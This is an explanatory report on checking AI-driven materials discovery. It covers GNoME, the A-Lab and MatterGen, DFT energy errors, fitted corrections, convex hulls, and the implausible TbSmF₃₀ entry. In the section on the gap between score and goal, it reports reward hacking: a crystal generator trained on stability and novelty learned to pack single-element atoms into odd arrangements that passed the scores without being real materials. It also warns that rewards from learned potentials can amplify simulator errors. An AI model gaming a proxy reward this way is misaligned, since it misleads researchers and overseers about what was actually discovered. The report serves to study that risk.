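# Overseeing AI scientific discovery when the verifier is an approximate simulator

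## How AI materials discovery works and why its checks matter

AI materials discovery is the use of machine learning to find solid compounds that nobody has yet made. Most of the work concerns inorganic crystals, which include semiconductors, magnets, battery electrodes and most ceramics. Chemists long found such compounds by mixing and heating powders and examining the results, and later by computing the properties of long lists of candidates before making any. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's move since then towards generating structures directly. A generative model produces new crystal structures in roughly the way an image model produces new pictures.

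In *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, 詹 (2026) reported for the newspaper Guangming Daily that an AI agent called ElementsClaw finished screening 2.4 million crystal structures in July 2026 and predicted 68,000 candidate superconductors. Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society told the newspaper that AI would rebuild how materials research works, but Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, has seen no major breakthrough in the past five or six years of AI materials research.

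No laboratory can try candidates at that rate, so researchers use calculations to decide most of what counts as a discovery. Chemists have disputed three prominent claims from this process.

Google DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) is a family of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports using it to find 381,000 new crystals calculated to be stable. Earlier work had found 48,000.

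The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a robotic laboratory that plans, runs and interprets its own syntheses. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Their *Author Correction* changed "novel" in the title to "inorganic" and acknowledged concerns about the compounds' novelty and identification.

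Microsoft's MatterGen is a generative model that can design materials to target a chosen property, such as resistance to compression. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, synthesised one of its proposals, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and found that its resistance to compression was within 20% of the value they had asked for.

### Crystals and the databases that list them

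A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern in all three dimensions. The repeating block is called the unit cell. A crystal can be described by the elements in its unit cell, the position of each atom, and the lengths and angles of the cell's edges. The ratio of the elements is called the composition. Different crystals can have the same composition, since diamond and graphite are both pure carbon. Crystallographers also sort crystals into 230 space groups by symmetry, meaning the rotations, reflections and shifts that leave the pattern unchanged.

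The unit cell used in a calculation normally has one definite element at each position. Real crystals often have site disorder, where two or more elements share a position at random, so the calculation has to replace that mixture with an ordered version.

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is the main record of what experimenters have found. Its publisher, FIZ Karlsruhe, describes it in *About ICSD* as an almost exhaustive list of the inorganic crystal structures published since 1913. A typical entry gives the formula, unit cell, space group, atomic positions and literature reference. The database held 335,032 structures on 2 April 2026, according to *ICSD News*. Some entries are theoretical; the previous release included about 35,000 of these, which users can search separately. The editors admit only fully characterised structures, so the database may lack compounds that people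 have made without working out their structures.

The other two databases that matter here, the Materials Project and Alexandria, consist mostly of calculations made with density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy. DFT is exact in principle, but practical calculations use approximations. A small team at Berkeley launched the Materials Project in 2011, and it now covers more than 200,000 materials and has over 650,000 registered users (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Alexandria is much larger. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.8 million computed structures and classifies 175,000 of them as stable.

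Models' predictions also become entries in these databases. Google DeepMind trained its first GNoME models on the Materials Project and then contributed nearly 400,000 compounds to it. By June 2026, 117,000 of these had been added, according to the release log in the Materials Project's *Database Versions*. A crystal proposed by one model can therefore become part of the reference data used to judge later proposals. The reference data also changes when errors are found. In November 2023 the Materials Project temporarily withdrew every compound containing ytterbium because its simplified treatment of that element's inner electrons had produced wrong energies.

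### From a proposal to a published claim

Details vary between groups, but the steps follow a common order. A generator first proposes a composition and a structure. The older method swaps some of the elements in a known crystal for chemically similar ones. Merchant and colleagues extended this method to produce more than a billion candidates. MatterGen instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from a random arrangement of atoms and removes the randomness step by step until something like a crystal is left.

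Next, a learned model screens the proposals. This is often a machine-learned potential, a neural network trained on DFT results that predicts energies and forces far faster than DFT. The program uses the predicted forces to relax the structure, shifting the atoms until the forces on them are close to zero. In the Alexandria workflow, a second network then estimates how stable the relaxed crystal is, and the researchers drop any crystal less stable than a cutoff. They set the cutoff partly by the class of material and partly by the computer time available for the next step.

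The next step is DFT, which Cavignac and colleagues describe as several orders of magnitude slower than any of the machine-learning stages. Their latest expansion began with 119 million generated candidates and added 1.3 million of them to the database after DFT calculations.

A crystal's stability depends on whether its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds, so researchers compare its energy with the convex hull, the lowest-energy set of known competing phases. (A phase here is a compound in one particular crystal structure.) The energy above hull is the distance from that set, in electronvolts per atom. At zero, no known combination of phases has a lower energy. Many groups also accept crystals slightly above the hull, commonly up to 0.1 eV/atom, and call them metastable. Of Alexandria's 1.3 million additions, 74,000 were new stable materials.

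An algorithm called a structure matcher then tests novelty by deciding, within set tolerances, whether two crystal descriptions are the same structure. Zeni and colleagues counted a MatterGen crystal as new if it matched nothing in a collection of about 968,000 known and computed structures. Generators are usually scored by the share of their output that is stable, unique and novel (SUN), where "unique" means that the generator has not produced the same crystal twice. A looser version, mSUN, requires metastability instead of stability.

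Researchers try to make a material only after this, when few candidates remain. For the MatterGen experiment, the researchers generated 32,768 candidate crystals, and automatic filters cut these to 75. Experts picked four of those to make, and one attempt worked.

In the A-Lab, models trained on the published literature suggest up to five initial recipes for each target. Robots mix the starting powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the result. Researchers usually identify the product with powder X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on the crystals in the powder. They then apply Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the parameters of a crystal model until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. A new target has no previously measured pattern to compare with, so even this experimental check relied on simulation. Szymanski and colleagues simulated the expected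 patterns from structures in the Materials Project, with a correction for DFT errors.

The last step is a paper that claims a discovery. Each step before it has its own way of going wrong:

| Step | What it accepts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Arrangements that resemble its source crystals or training data | Whether they are stable, except as far as those data imply it |
| Learned screening model | Candidates with a low predicted energy | Its own errors on unfamiliar chemistry |
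| DFT | A relaxed structure with a computed energy | Errors in the approximation, and most effects of temperature |
| Convex hull | Energies on the hull or within a threshold of it | Competing phases that nobody has computed |
| Structure matcher | Structures with no match in the chosen database | Known compounds absent from the database, or present in a different description |
| Synthesis | A recipe that gives a solid product | The product's identity; nor does a failed recipe rule a compound out |
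| Powder diffraction | A crystal model that fits the measured pattern | Differences between structures with nearly identical patterns |
| Publication | A claim that satisfies the referees | Mistakes in lists too long to check entry by entry |

### The gap between the score and the goal

Chemists want a material that is new, makeable and useful. The computational part of the process looks for low computed energy and no match in a database. The method works because these criteria overlap with what chemists want, but they are not the same. A compound can have a low energy and no practical way to make it, a limit that Merchant and colleagues list among the open problems. The basic score does not measure usefulness unless somebody adds a calculation for a particular property.

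In *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark from the startup Discovered Materials, seven language models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. All seven found materials that passed the computational tests, from 1.3 to 4.0 per run on average. Only one material, from one model, had a plausible synthesis route. This is a company's own benchmark on a single narrow task, so the ratio should not be applied to crystals in general, but it shows that far more materials can pass the computational tests than have a plausible synthesis route.

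In AI safety research, a verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a claimed discovery, whether a calculation, an algorithm, an experiment or a person. A proxy reward is a computable score that stands in for what people want, as SUN does for useful new materials. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy reward without achieving the goal behind it.

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a crystal generator to score well on stability and novelty. It learned to pack the atoms of a single element, such as magnesium, into unfamiliar arrangements. These counted as metastable, unique and novel, but no chemist would call them new materials.

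Scalable oversight means methods of checking the work of AI systems when people cannot check all of it directly. The scale is clear from the A-Lab, which attempted 58 targets in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt GNoME's 381,000 crystals once. The A-Lab now iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, but people still have to verify and interpret its results.

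### A filter, a training reward and a piece of evidence

Whether an approximate simulator is good enough depends on what people use it for. "Simulator" here covers both DFT and the learned potentials that approximate it.

The least risky use of an approximate simulator is as a filter that decides which candidates get a more thorough check. If the filter wrongly accepts a crystal, one calculation or experiment is wasted, and the next check may catch the mistake. Wrong rejections are harder to notice because nobody looks at those crystals again. They make the search less productive, but they do not put false claims into the literature.

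Using the simulator as a training reward is riskier. Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, fine-tuned a crystal generator against a learned potential called CHGNet, with the reward

r = −tanh((E − 0.1)/0.2)

where E is the crystal's predicted energy relative to the hull, in eV/atom. A crystal 0.1 eV/atom above the hull earns zero, one exactly on the hull earns about 0.46, and the reward climbs towards 1 as the predicted energy sinks further. Training then pushes the generator towards whatever earns more. The reward contains no information about the real crystal beyond CHGNet's estimate, so an arrangement whose energy CHGNet badly underestimates pays as well as one that is truly stable. A filter meets such errors only when a candidate happens to contain one, whereas training can make them more common.

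A simulator's results can also be the evidence for a published claim, and then there may be no later check. GNoME used its simulator, DFT, both to filter candidates and as evidence. Its networks, trained on DFT energies, chose the candidates, and new DFT calculations confirmed the choices and supplied training data for the next round. Those same calculations support the published count of stable crystals. Merchant and colleagues saw the danger and recomputed part of the list with a more accurate form of DFT to check that the search had not overfitted the simulation's settings. In Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) nonetheless wrote of expanding "the number of stable materials known to humanity" to 421,000. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the new materials.

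One simulator can fill more than one of these roles in the same study. Nazarov and colleagues used CHGNet's energies both to reward their generator and to decide which of its crystals counted as stable in the reported results. Any error in CHGNet that the generator learned to exploit would also have raised the published score.

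## Where density functional theory gets energies wrong

CHGNet and other learned potentials are trained on DFT energies, so even a potential that reproduced those energies perfectly would have the same errors as DFT. Most of these errors come from one approximate term in an otherwise exact equation.

### From electron density to formation energy

Every electron in a crystal repels every other, and solving the quantum-mechanical equations for all of them together is out of reach except for very small systems. DFT works instead with the electron density n(r), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point r. A theorem from 1964 guarantees that this density determines the lowest energy the electrons can have. In practice the energy is a sum of five terms:

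E[n] = T[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + ½ ∬ n(r) n(r′)/|r − r′| dr dr′ + E_nuc + E_xc[n]

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. The next term is the attraction between the electrons and the nuclei, the double integral is the density's electrical repulsion of itself, and E_nuc is the repulsion between nuclei. A program can calculate all of these accurately. E_xc, the exchange–correlation energy, is everything left over. It includes the effects of electrons with the same spin keeping apart (exchange) and of all electrons avoiding one another as they move (correlation). Nobody has a usable exact formula for this term, so every practical calculation uses an approximation, called an exchange–correlation functional. The program starts from a guessed density, works out how the electrons would respond to it, and repeats until the density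 stops changing, then reports the total energy.

A total energy means little until somebody compares it with another. The usual comparison is with the pure elements, which gives the formation energy. Mutter, Urban and Elsässer (2020), in *Determination of Formation Energies and Phase Diagrams of Transition Metal Oxides*, define it for an oxide with l atoms of an element A and m atoms of oxygen. Divided by the number of atoms, their formula is

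E_form = [E(A_l O_m) − l μ(A) − m μ(O)] / (l + m)

Here μ(A) is the computed energy per atom of pure A in its most stable form, and μ(O) is half the energy of an O₂ molecule. A negative result means the elements release energy when they combine. An error in the energy of the compound or of either element affects the result.

### The approximations in use

Physicists have proposed many functionals, and the more accurate ones generally use more information about the electrons at each point.

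| Approximation | What it uses or adds | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local density approximation (LDA) | The density at each point, treated as part of a uniform electron gas | Cheapest; makes most bonds too strong |
| PBE, a generalised gradient approximation (GGA) | How steeply the density changes | Slightly more than LDA; makes most compounds look less stable than they are, relative to the elements |
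| PBE+U | An energy penalty on partly filled d or f orbitals | About the same as PBE; somebody has to choose U for each metal |
| r2SCAN, a meta-GGA | The electrons' local kinetic energy | More than PBE; exaggerates the magnetism of iron |
| Hybrids such as HSE06 | A share of exact exchange from an older theory, Hartree–Fock | Dozens of times PBE+U; unreliable for magnetic metals |

r2SCAN is a revision of an earlier meta-GGA called SCAN, whose calculations often failed to settle on a stable answer. The cost of hybrids explains why no large database relies on them. Jain, Hautier and colleagues (2011), in *Formation enthalpies by mixing GGA and GGA + U calculations*, cite a study of oxides in which HSE06 took about 40 times as much computing as PBE+U. Merchant and colleagues used PBE for GNoME, with the Materials Project's values of U, and kept r2SCAN for their partial recheck.

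### How large each error is

The repulsion term in the energy expression includes each electron's repulsion of itself, because an electron's own charge is part of the density. The exact exchange–correlation energy would cancel this self-interaction, but LDA and PBE cancel only part of it. The remaining error is largest for electrons in compact orbitals, such as the d orbitals of transition metals and the f orbitals of rare earths, and it makes the calculation spread these electrons out too much. According to Jain and colleagues, PBE-type functionals can get the energy of oxidation and reduction reactions in oxides wrong by more than 1 eV per formula unit (the atoms in one chemical formula).

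PBE+U counters this by adding an energy penalty for partly filled orbitals. For a single orbital that is a fraction f full, the penalty is (U/2) f(1 − f), which is zero when the orbital is empty or full. Jain and colleagues use U = 4.0 eV for iron in oxides, which gives a penalty of 0.5 eV for a half-full orbital. The best value of U differs between metals, and a value that suits one compound may not suit another. The rules in the Materials Project's *Anion and GGA/GGA+U Mixing* apply +U only to oxides and fluorides of eight transition metals, including iron, cobalt and nickel.

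Rare earths are not on that list, although their f electrons are compact too. Kothakonda, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the r2SCAN density functional for the thermodynamic stability of solids*, compared formation energies from several functionals with measured values for more than 1,000 solids. SCAN was the best of the meta-GGAs on rare-earth compounds, but its average error for them was still 0.097 eV/atom. Some groups leave these elements out. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, mentions a screening by An and colleagues that excluded 142 rare-earth compounds because the treatment of their f electrons was too uncertain. GNoME does not exclude them, and lanthanides, the main group of rare earths, appear in 59% of its crystals that have r2SCAN energies.

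Gases cause a different problem. PBE makes the O₂ molecule too stable, which lowers μ(O) and makes every oxide look less stable than it is. Mutter and colleagues compared calculated formation energies with experiment for a series of oxides without transition metals. Except for the oxides of thallium and lead, the errors were all close to 0.64 eV per oxygen atom, with a typical deviation of 0.09 eV. The 0.64 eV also includes the small difference between a calculation at absolute zero and a measurement at room temperature. Half the atoms in magnesium oxide are oxygen, so its error is about 0.32 eV/atom, three times the usual cutoff for calling a crystal metastable. For fluorine, Wang, Kingsbury and colleagues (2021) fitted a correction of 0.462 eV per atom to experimental data in *A framework for quantifying uncertainty in DFT energy corrections*.

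Missing dispersion forces matter less for energies. These are weak attractions between atoms or layers whose electron clouds fluctuate together. PBE largely misses them, and r2SCAN includes some of them. When Kothakonda and colleagues added a dispersion term to r2SCAN, the average error in formation energy rose slightly, from 0.092 to 0.099 eV/atom, but the predicted crystal volumes improved. For cobalt iodide, the term cut r2SCAN's overestimate of the volume from 7% to 1.6%.

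DFT normally treats atoms as motionless at absolute zero, whereas chemists measure formation energies at room temperature. Wang and colleagues estimate that thermal vibrations change the energy by up to 0.02–0.03 eV/atom, and that zero-point motion, which persists at absolute zero, changes it by a few thousandths of an eV/atom. Heat affects most crystalline solids similarly, so much of the effect cancels when two solids are compared. The 0 K calculation also omits the entropy of site disorder, which matters for a large part of the GNoME list.

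Databases add further error by simplifying magnetism. The Materials Project calculates most magnetic compounds with all their atomic moments pointing the same way, although in many real compounds neighbouring moments point in opposite directions. The effect on the energy can range from below 0.01 to above 0.1 eV/atom, depending on the compound.

### Why errors cancel between similar compounds

Despite these large errors, DFT is useful for deciding stability to within 0.1 eV/atom. A crystal's stability usually depends on its energy relative to other compounds, and similar compounds have similar errors, which partly cancel in the comparison.

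Kothakonda and colleagues tested the PBE, SCAN and r2SCAN functionals on 987 solids. For formation energies from the pure elements, PBE's average error was 0.194 eV/atom and r2SCAN's was 0.083. For the 233 solids whose stability is measured only against other compounds, all three functionals had average errors of about 0.035 eV/atom, close to the experimental uncertainty of 0.03. For another 416, whose stability is measured against a mixture of elements and compounds, r2SCAN's average error was 0.067 eV/atom and PBE's was somewhat larger.

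Suppose a functional gets the energy of each atom of element e wrong by the same amount δ_e in every compound. If e makes up a fraction x_e of the atoms in a crystal, the crystal's energy per atom is wrong by Σ x_e δ_e. The competing phases contain the same elements in the same overall proportions, so their energy is wrong by the same amount, and subtracting one energy from the other cancels the error.

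In a pure element, or in a compound with very different bonding, δ_e takes another value and the subtraction leaves something behind. Jain and colleagues give the example of making the oxide FeAl₂O₄ from a metal alloy:

FeAl + Al + 2 O₂ → FeAl₂O₄

The measured energy of this reaction is −19.861 eV. PBE underestimates its size by 0.930 eV, and PBE+U, applied to both the alloy and the oxide, underestimates it by 0.984 eV. These errors equal 0.13–0.14 eV/atom over the seven atoms in the formula. Electrons move freely through the alloy but stay close to their atoms in the oxide, and neither method describes both materials well.

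Jain and colleagues then split the reaction into steps. They used PBE to separate the alloy into iron and aluminium, which gave an error of 0.126 eV. For the last step, which turns Fe₂O₃, aluminium and oxygen into FeAl₂O₄, they used PBE+U and an adjusted energy for O₂, which gave an error of only 0.012 eV. They used the measured energy for the remaining step, the oxidation of iron to Fe₂O₃, where the electrons change from one kind of behaviour to the other. The total error fell to 0.114 eV, or about 0.016 eV/atom.

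Density functional theory predicts the energies of reactions within one class of compound well, even without this splitting. The Materials Project cites a study of 135 ternary oxides (oxides of two other elements) forming from simpler oxides. The errors in the calculated reaction energies were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.024 eV/atom.

As Aduru points out, cancellation of errors does not help when the error is specific to one competing phase. Kothakonda and colleagues found that r2SCAN gives metallic iron a magnetic moment of 2.76 Bohr magnetons, compared with a measured 2.22. PBE gives 2.18, which is much closer. If r2SCAN's excess magnetism makes iron metal look too stable, every compound that could break down into iron metal will look less stable than it is. Aduru thinks the excess magnetism could plausibly explain why r2SCAN and PBE disagree so often about iron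 compounds, but has not tested this.

### Corrections fitted to experiment

Most databases patch the remaining errors by adding fixed amounts to the computed energies. The Materials Project adopted Wang and colleagues' scheme in 2021. They took 222 compounds with measured formation energies, calculated how far DFT was from each measurement, and assumed that the difference was a sum of contributions from particular atoms. For the vanadium oxide V₂O₅, for example, they wrote

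difference = 5 ε(oxide) + 2 ε(V)

where each ε is an unknown correction per atom. They solved the equations for all 222 compounds together, giving less weight to uncertain measurements. The result was −0.687 eV for each oxygen atom in an oxide and −1.700 eV for each vanadium atom. V₂O₅ therefore receives −6.8 eV in all, or nearly −1 eV/atom, which is about ten times the usual metastability cutoff.

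The oxygen correction mainly compensates for the calculated O₂ molecule being too stable. The vanadium correction is needed because the database calculates V₂O₅ with PBE+U and vanadium metal with PBE, and the penalty in PBE+U shifts the whole energy scale. When Jain and colleagues compared oxides calculated with PBE+U to iron metal calculated with PBE, the result was off by about 1.7 eV per iron atom. Using PBE+U for the metals as well still gave an average error of 0.464 eV/atom across 49 ternary oxides. Using PBE for the metals, PBE+U for the oxides and a fitted correction to join them reduced the average relative error from 21% to under 2%.

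The average error in Wang and colleagues' scheme is 0.051 eV/atom over the 222 compounds, which is probably optimistic because they fitted the corrections to the same compounds. They had also left out compounds that did not suit the method, including all those containing lanthanides and most with groups such as phosphate or sulphate, because these were consistently far from the fitted values. The database still applies the oxygen and fluorine corrections to lanthanide compounds, so a GNoME fluoride with two lanthanides gets a correction fitted without any lanthanide fluorides.

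Even where the corrections apply, their uncertainty can change whether a compound near the hull is predicted to be stable. Wang and colleagues recalculated the stability of compounds of scandium, tungsten and oxygen 50,000 times, varying the energies within the uncertainty of the fit. Scandium tungstate, which experiments show to be stable, came out 0.007 ± 0.007 eV/atom above the hull.

Comparing a corrected energy with an uncorrected one is much worse, and it still happens by accident. In 2026, Nissen reported in *MP2020 anion correction dropped for mixed-anion compounds (oxynitrides)* that the Materials Project's software was omitting the nitrogen correction in compounds that also contain oxygen. The zirconium oxynitride Zr₂ON₂ received a correction of −0.14 eV/atom instead of −0.28, while its competitors, zirconium oxide and zirconium nitride, received their full corrections. The database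 therefore placed Zr₂ON₂ 0.126 eV/atom above the hull, but by Nissen's calculation it belongs on the hull. A screen with a cutoff of 0.1 eV/atom would have rejected it because of a failed lookup in the code.

A software update can also change a compound's energy without anyone recalculating it. The forum post *MaterialsProject 2020 Compatibility was implicitly changed from v2024.7.18* traces the −0.13 eV/atom correction on a gold antimonide to a revised list of the charges that elements commonly take. Anyone who combines old and new downloads could have two different energies for the same compound.

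### TbSmF₃₀, a crystal with fluorine molecules inside

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined part of the GNoME list as experimental chemists and picked out TbSmF₃₀, a compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine. Terbium and samarium normally lose three electrons each, and each fluorine atom takes one, so the two metals can supply electrons for six fluorine atoms, but the formula has 30. In the predicted structure, many of the surplus atoms have paired up as F₂, the molecule found in fluorine gas. Some of these molecules sit alone in the crystal, and others link the metal atoms' surroundings together. Cheetham and Seshadri know of no reported fluoride with either feature and think both highly improbable at ordinary pressure.

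A charge-balance rule would have rejected TbSmF₃₀ before any energy calculation. Merchant and colleagues used such a rule in early experiments with partial substitution, then dropped it because they got more candidates without it. They had reason to be lenient, since strict charge balance also excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄. But without the rule, screening out TbSmF₃₀ depended on the energy calculation, which failed to exclude it.

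Cheetham and Seshadri tentatively suggest that entries like this come from the difficulty of assigning an energy to a gas such as F₂. The Materials Project's correction rules, which Aduru says GNoME's stability labels also use, show how that could happen. In *MP Compatibility and energy corrections*, a developer of the database told KyuJung_Jun that the rules correct the energies of compounds but not those of elemental gases. The software adds −0.462 eV for each fluorine atom in a compound if it classes fluorine as the negatively charged element. When it cannot find sensible charges for a formula, it applies the correction to the element that attracts electrons most strongly, according to a warning message Xuetian_Li posted in *Disappearance of Energy Corrections for mp‑1100405 (ScTeRh) under GGA/GGA+U*. In TbSmF₃₀, that element is fluorine.

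The natural competitors of TbSmF₃₀ are the ordinary fluorides TbF₃ and SmF₃, plus twelve molecules of F₂ gas. The correction then works out as follows:

- TbSmF₃₀ has 30 corrected fluorine atoms: 30 × (−0.462) = −13.9 eV.
- TbF₃ and SmF₃ have six between them: 6 × (−0.462) = −2.8 eV.
- The twelve F₂ molecules get nothing.

The difference is −11.1 eV. Spread over 32 atoms, it favours TbSmF₃₀ by about 0.35 eV/atom.

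The correction is justified for an ordinary fluoride because PBE overestimates the stability of F₂ gas and the compound contains no F₂. If a crystal does contain F₂ molecules, PBE overestimates their stability too, so the errors in the crystal and the gas would mostly cancel without a correction. Correcting the crystal therefore introduces an error. Wang and colleagues' scheme guards against this for oxygen by basing the correction on the distance between oxygen atoms, but it makes no such adjustment for fluorine. The oxygen correction is −0.687 eV per atom in an ordinary oxide, −0.465 in a peroxide, where oxygen atoms are bonded in pairs, and −0.161 in a superoxide, where the pairs are closer to O₂ molecules.

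By this arithmetic, the correction is large enough to make TbSmF₃₀ look stable, but that does not prove the correction is the cause. Recalculating the energy without the correction on the paired fluorine atoms would settle the matter. GNoME's fluorides may have other problems, since by Aduru's count PBE and r2SCAN give conflicting results about their stability more than three times as often as they do for GNoME's other halides.

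### What newer functionals improve

In recent benchmarks, r2SCAN's error is roughly half of PBE's when a compound's energy is compared with that of its pure elements. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) reports average errors against experiment of 0.164 eV/atom for PBE and 0.087 for r2SCAN. The two functionals differ most for ionic compounds, by 0.181 eV/atom on average. *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (2026) reports average errors of 0.080 and 0.084 eV/atom for the Materials Project's r2SCAN energies on two groups of crystals.

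The tests by Kothakonda and colleagues showed that r2SCAN is no better than PBE when compounds compete only with other compounds, and this comparison often decides whether a proposed crystal is stable. For alloys made only of transition metals, r2SCAN is slightly worse, with an average error of 0.086 eV/atom compared with 0.070 for PBE. Replacing PBE with r2SCAN would therefore reduce the need for gas corrections, but it would not make every stability label more reliable.

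r2SCAN is also becoming available at the screening stage. MatPES, a dataset that *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (2025) introduced, contains PBE and r2SCAN calculations for training machine-learned potentials. Huang and colleagues, whose work Aduru describes, used 380,190 of its structures that have both. A potential trained on r2SCAN data can pass on some of that functional's accuracy at a small fraction of its cost. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) tested one potential in two modes on a set of molecular energies, and its weighted average error was 10.5 kcal/mol in the r2SCAN mode and 15.4 in the PBE mode (about 0.46 and 0.67 eV). Such a potential also learns r2SCAN's faults, including any that come from exaggerated magnetism.

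Another approach is to have a neural network learn the exchange–correlation term itself. Luise, Huang and Vogels (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a functional called Skala on energies from more exact methods that need far more computation. Its error on a standard benchmark of main-group molecules is 2.8 kcal/mol, or about 0.12 eV. That is better than the best hybrids, and Skala needs only roughly as much computation as a meta-GGA. O₂ and F₂ are main-group molecules, so a functional of this kind might eventually remove the gas error at its source. But the benchmark contains no transition-metal oxides or rare-earth fluorides, so it doesn't test the self-interaction problem in those solids. Work on solids has begun with *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026), which adds Skala to a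 program that handles both solids and molecules.

### Errors that recur

Kothakonda and colleagues test whether a functional is wrong in the same direction each time by comparing its mean error with its mean absolute error. The mean absolute error ignores the sign of each error, while in the mean error overestimates offset underestimates. The errors are systematic, all in one direction, if the two averages are the same size, and scattered and essentially random if the mean error is close to zero.

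Band gaps are a clear example of systematic error. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a solid. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) compares computed and measured gaps for 24 solids. PBE has a mean error of −1.66 eV and a mean absolute error of 1.66 eV, so it underestimates essentially every gap. r2SCAN also underestimates them, by 1.26 eV on average. AI agents produced a revised version, r2SCAN+, with a smaller mean error of −0.92 eV, but its mean absolute error is 0.96 eV, so the remaining error is still almost entirely systematic. The hybrid HSE06 also underestimates gaps, by 0.62 eV on average.

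PBE's errors in formation energies are also strongly biased in one direction, while the errors for reactions between oxides scatter around zero. This scatter is random only in the sense that the error varies between compounds with no obvious pattern. Repeating a DFT calculation with the same settings gives the same error.

A search that learns from DFT energies can exploit only errors that recur, because it needs a pattern to learn. For example, it could learn to propose a type of crystal whose stability DFT consistently overestimates. An isolated error can still wrongly put a single crystal on the list of stable materials, but it doesn't help the search find more such errors.

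An error that averages out over a whole dataset can still recur within one family of compounds. Mutter and colleagues found a small example in the oxides of silicon, germanium and tin, whose errors all differed slightly from the common oxygen error in the same direction. The fluorine correction could produce a much larger effect, because it lowers the energy by 0.46 eV for every surplus fluorine atom, whatever metals the crystal contains. This may explain TbSmF₃₀ and other GNoME entries in which Cheetham and Seshadri found far more negative ions than the metals could balance.

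## From energies to millions of "stable" crystals

Even an exact energy would not settle whether a crystal is stable, because the answer also depends on which competing phases are in the convex hull. Google DeepMind gave two totals for GNoME, 2.2 million crystals and about 381,000, because it compared the results with two different hulls.

### Building a convex hull

Researchers build a hull by plotting the formation energy of every known or predicted compound against its composition and connecting the lowest points, as *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) explains. With two elements, the hull is a chain of straight lines. Each line gives the energy of a mixture of the two phases at its ends, so a compound above the line could lower its energy by separating into those phases.

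For a candidate crystal c, the distance from the hull is

ΔE(c) = E_form(c) − min Σ wᵢ E_form(i)

Here wᵢ is the fraction of the atoms in phase i, and the minimum is over all mixtures of known phases with the same overall composition as c. A positive result is the energy above hull. A negative result means the candidate has a lower energy than every known mixture, so it becomes part of the hull and its energy above hull is zero.

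This example uses two imaginary elements, A and B, with invented energies. The pure elements have a formation energy of zero by definition, and the compound AB has one of −0.40 eV/atom. The hull runs from A down to AB and back up to B. The table compares two other compounds with the hull.

| Compound | Formation energy (eV/atom) | Best competing mixture | Distance from hull (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
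| A₃B | −0.15 | AB and A, at −0.20 | +0.05 |
| AB₃, a new candidate | −0.25 | AB and B, at −0.20 | −0.05 |
| AB₃, once somebody has computed AB₂ | −0.25 | AB₂ and B, at −0.30 | +0.05 |

A₃B is metastable by the usual cutoff of 0.1 eV/atom. AB₃ lies below the hull, so it counts as a new stable material. Then someone computes a compound nobody had considered, AB₂, and finds a formation energy of −0.40 eV/atom. Four atoms of AB₃ can separate into three atoms of AB₂ and one of pure B, with an average energy of ¾ × (−0.40) = −0.30 eV/atom. AB₃ is therefore unstable by 0.05 eV/atom, although its energy was correct and has not changed.

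Adding a phase can lower the hull or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Missing phases can therefore only make candidates look more stable than they are. DFT errors can make them look either more or less stable.

With three elements, the hull becomes a surface over a triangle of compositions, and each further element adds a dimension and many more possible competitors. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the larger hulls, built from the Alexandria database, with 166,000 entries covering 89 elements. There are 2.4 million ways to choose four of those elements, so more than nine in ten of these combinations must have no four-element entry. A candidate from such a combination competes only with the elements and compounds of fewer elements.

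De Breuck and colleagues also measured how much the choice of hull matters. They recalculated 182,000 hypothetical crystals from WBM, a dataset made by swapping elements in known structures. Of these, 21.5% were stable relative to a hull derived from the Materials Project, and 12.5% were stable relative to the Alexandria hull, calculated with the same settings. About four in ten of the crystals that had seemed stable no longer did, because the second hull contained more competitors.

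### How GNoME searched

Merchant and colleagues started from 2021 snapshots of two computed databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), and generated candidates in two ways.

One route began with the structures of known crystals and swapped some of their elements. Earlier researchers had used existing compounds to estimate the probability that one ion can replace another. Merchant and colleagues altered these probabilities to allow more unusual swaps, and also allowed a swap to replace only some of an element's atoms. In a perovskite with the formula A₂B₂X₆, for example, an ordinary swap replaces both B atoms, while a partial swap replaces one and gives the double perovskite A₂BB′X₆. The program limited the number of combinations by skipping replacements that were equivalent by symmetry to ones already considered. Partial swaps contributed to 232,477 of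 the final 381,000 crystals.

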